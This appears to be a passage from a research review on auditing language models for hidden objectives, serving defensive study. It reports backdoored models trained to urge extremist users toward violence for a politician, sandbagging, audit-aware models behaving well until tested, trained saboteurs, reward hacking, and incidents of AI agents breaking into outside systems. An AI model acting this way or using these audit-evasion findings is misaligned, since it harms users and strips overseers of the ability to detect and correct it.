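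In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (May 2026) tested a backdoor with a more flexible trigger. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to favor a particular politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. They did so in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition, but in at most 2.5% of similar conversations where the user's views didn't meet it. When a different politician would benefit, the rate was at most 1%.

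The auditors had black-box access and one of five levels of knowledge. At the first three levels, they didn't know who the politician was, and none of the five prompting methods revealed the loyalty in any model, even when the auditors knew what kind of user activated it. When they knew the politician but not what activated the loyalty, the best result for any combination of method and model was 17%, and many combinations found nothing.

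Auditors who knew both could make the trained models show the behavior in 40 to 50% of Petri's conversations. But the smallest model's answers looked loyal 70% of the time even before the researchers trained it, so auditors with complete knowledge still needed an unmodified model for comparison.

Searching the training data was more effective. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 randomly chosen training conversations by how concerning they were. It could pick out poisoned conversations even when they made up only 3.125% of the data, though less precisely than at higher shares. At that share, a sample of 100 contains about three poisoned conversations on average and has about a 4% chance of containing none. A sample that size would almost certainly miss an attack as small as the one by Souly and colleagues.

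However, a more complex backdoor may leave more evidence. Under similar conditions, a backdoor with a fixed trigger worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples, while the secret loyalty took much longer to learn. An attacker who wants a flexible trigger may therefore have to add more poisoned examples to the training data, and a developer who keeps that data can look for them.

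### Training a model on the suspected behavior

A defender who is allowed to train the suspect model can also measure how quickly it learns. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (November 2026) proposed training the model on examples of a suspected behavior while allowing only a small share of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behavior in some hidden context should need only a small change to show it everywhere, whereas a model without the behavior has to learn it from scratch.

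They measure this with the ratio

R = (behavior score after training a share p of the weights) / (score after training all of them).

A value of R near 1 means that the small change was enough. For example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it didn't run, but only prompts found by a large search bring this out. When 5% of the trainable weights could change, R was 0.64 for this behavior and 0 for lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that the same search had not found in the model. The share of weights allowed to change can't be too small or too large, because the model learns nothing with too few and any behavior with too many.

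Kane and colleagues also tested smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. These had been trained on conversations and on examples of confessions to avoid, the combination that had been hardest for the AI investigator. Limited-parameter fine-tuning separated all seven models from the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly when 10 to 20% of the trainable weights could change. The fine-tuning examples didn't have to match the hidden behavior exactly. For example, to test the model that opposed AI regulation, the researchers used answers that dismissed a company's internal safety checks.

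These seven models had first passed a check that they showed their behavior clearly enough compared with Qwen3-14B. This ensured there was something to find but may also have removed the hardest cases. The models also predate the method, so nobody had trained them to resist it.

An auditor using this method doesn't need the trigger but must guess the behavior, because each set of examples tests for only one kind of behavior. A positive result doesn't reveal the trigger. The researchers did not establish the method's true-positive or false-positive rate and did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

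### Are model organisms fair tests?

All these results depend on how closely the model organisms resemble models with real hidden objectives. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) argues that a good model organism should reliably show the intended behavior, keep the original model's general abilities, and produce natural text and internal activity. Researchers have usually concentrated on the first of these.

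An October 2026 study examined 80 published models that followed a hidden rule, for example when deciding whether to buy a car. The models' chat quality was 85.7% of the original model's, and their written reasoning scored 46.7% on a scale where 100% means a judge can't distinguish it from the original's. When asked to explain a decision, a model trained only to answer "yes" or "no" might give no explanation. An auditor could fail to find such a model's rule because the training had damaged the model, not because the rule was well hidden.

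Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained these models on pairs of better and worse answers, which restored much of the general ability they had lost. The researchers then tried to recover the rules with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activity into words. The tool's results improved most on the models whose general abilities had improved most. This is a correlation, but it suggests that damage to model organisms can make a useful tool appear ineffective.

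Other flaws can make an auditing tool look better than it is. Training on invented documents can leave such strong traces in a model's internal activity that words about the planted behavior show up there even when the model processes unrelated text. A detector that finds these traces may fail on a model that acquired its objective in another way.

One remedy is to mix the trained model with the original:

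W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁,

where W₀ stands for the original weights, W₁ for the weights after training, and q for a number between 0 and 1. A lower q makes the model more natural but weakens the planted behavior. The researchers look for a value that keeps enough of both.

It is unclear whether model organisms are easier or harder to audit than the models they stand in for. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that theirs may be easier, because training for one narrow behavior changes a small, readable part of the network. Taylor and colleagues point out that theirs may be harder in one way, because they trained the models directly to sandbag. A model that worked out for itself when to sandbag might reveal its plan in its written reasoning.

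Hacker-Opus is probably a better test than most, since its behavior came from large-scale training and not from examples of the behavior. Its developers found it very hard to tell from normal behavioral evaluations that the model was misaligned.

### What a clean audit supports

Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective and that an audit never flags a model without one. If the audit catches 58% of hidden objectives, the success rate of AuditBench's best tool, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If it catches only 22%, the average on the hardest models, the chance falls to about 8%. If someone has trained the model until it would pass this audit whether or not it had a hidden objective, the chance stays at 10% after a clean result.

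An auditor has to say what kind of opponent the audit could have caught. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three Claude models to sabotage work at Anthropic but not to conceal it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor then identified all five models correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The human found the other two by reading the most suspicious conversations. The paper concludes that Anthropic's audits would probably catch a model that sabotaged the company openly, but doesn't extend this conclusion to one that hides its sabotage.

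An audit that catches overt saboteurs can still miss other problems. In September 2026, after Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed any sign of misalignment this severe.

A model that recognizes an audit can also behave well until the audit ends. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how well conversations from the auditing program Petri passed for real use. Giving Petri real instructions, tools and code raised its average score from 4.6% to 32.8%, but a model that looked for signs of a test could presumably still find them in many conversations.

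Training data and earlier checkpoints help when a model might behave well only during the audit, because the model can't change them. The checkpoint from before Hacker-Opus's reward-hacking training never made an unauthorized attack in the simulations. A developer who kept that checkpoint could compare it with the later model and trace the change to the training in between.

Even unrelated models can serve as references. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) used four public models to learn which features of internal activity are common, then looked for activity in a fifth model that those features didn't explain. In all six runs, the feature that stood out most corresponded to the objective they had planted. But the objectives were conspicuous, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand.

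Outside auditors often get much less than this. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they couldn't query the main model involved. But additional access isn't always equally useful. In Goyal and colleagues' own experiments on detecting lies by language models, access to one hidden layer was crucial, while further layers added little.

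A developer may also want to keep some detection methods out of training, which means never training a model on their results or using those results to choose between training recipes. This is compatible with Kerckhoffs's rule, which advises against relying on the secrecy of a method, because researchers can still publish the methods and outsiders can test them. Secrecy adds some protection against a human attacker, and perhaps against a model that could otherwise learn about the method from its training data.

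Relying on a test that has influenced training is risky because a measure becomes less useful once people optimize for it (Goodhart's law). In its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic considers this risk to its alignment assessment and judges it to be small. After the security incidents, Anthropic added tests for the behaviors that its audits had missed. These tests are useful, but a pass will become weaker evidence if developers adjust training until models pass them.

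An audit report should therefore state how a hidden objective could have entered the model, what the attacker could have known about the tests, and whether anyone had used those tests during training. It should also state what access the auditor had and the false-positive rate. The models with a secret loyalty would have passed a black-box audit by someone who didn't know which politician they favored. That auditor could truthfully report that the models showed no loyalty on the prompts tested, but couldn't conclude that they had no loyalty.
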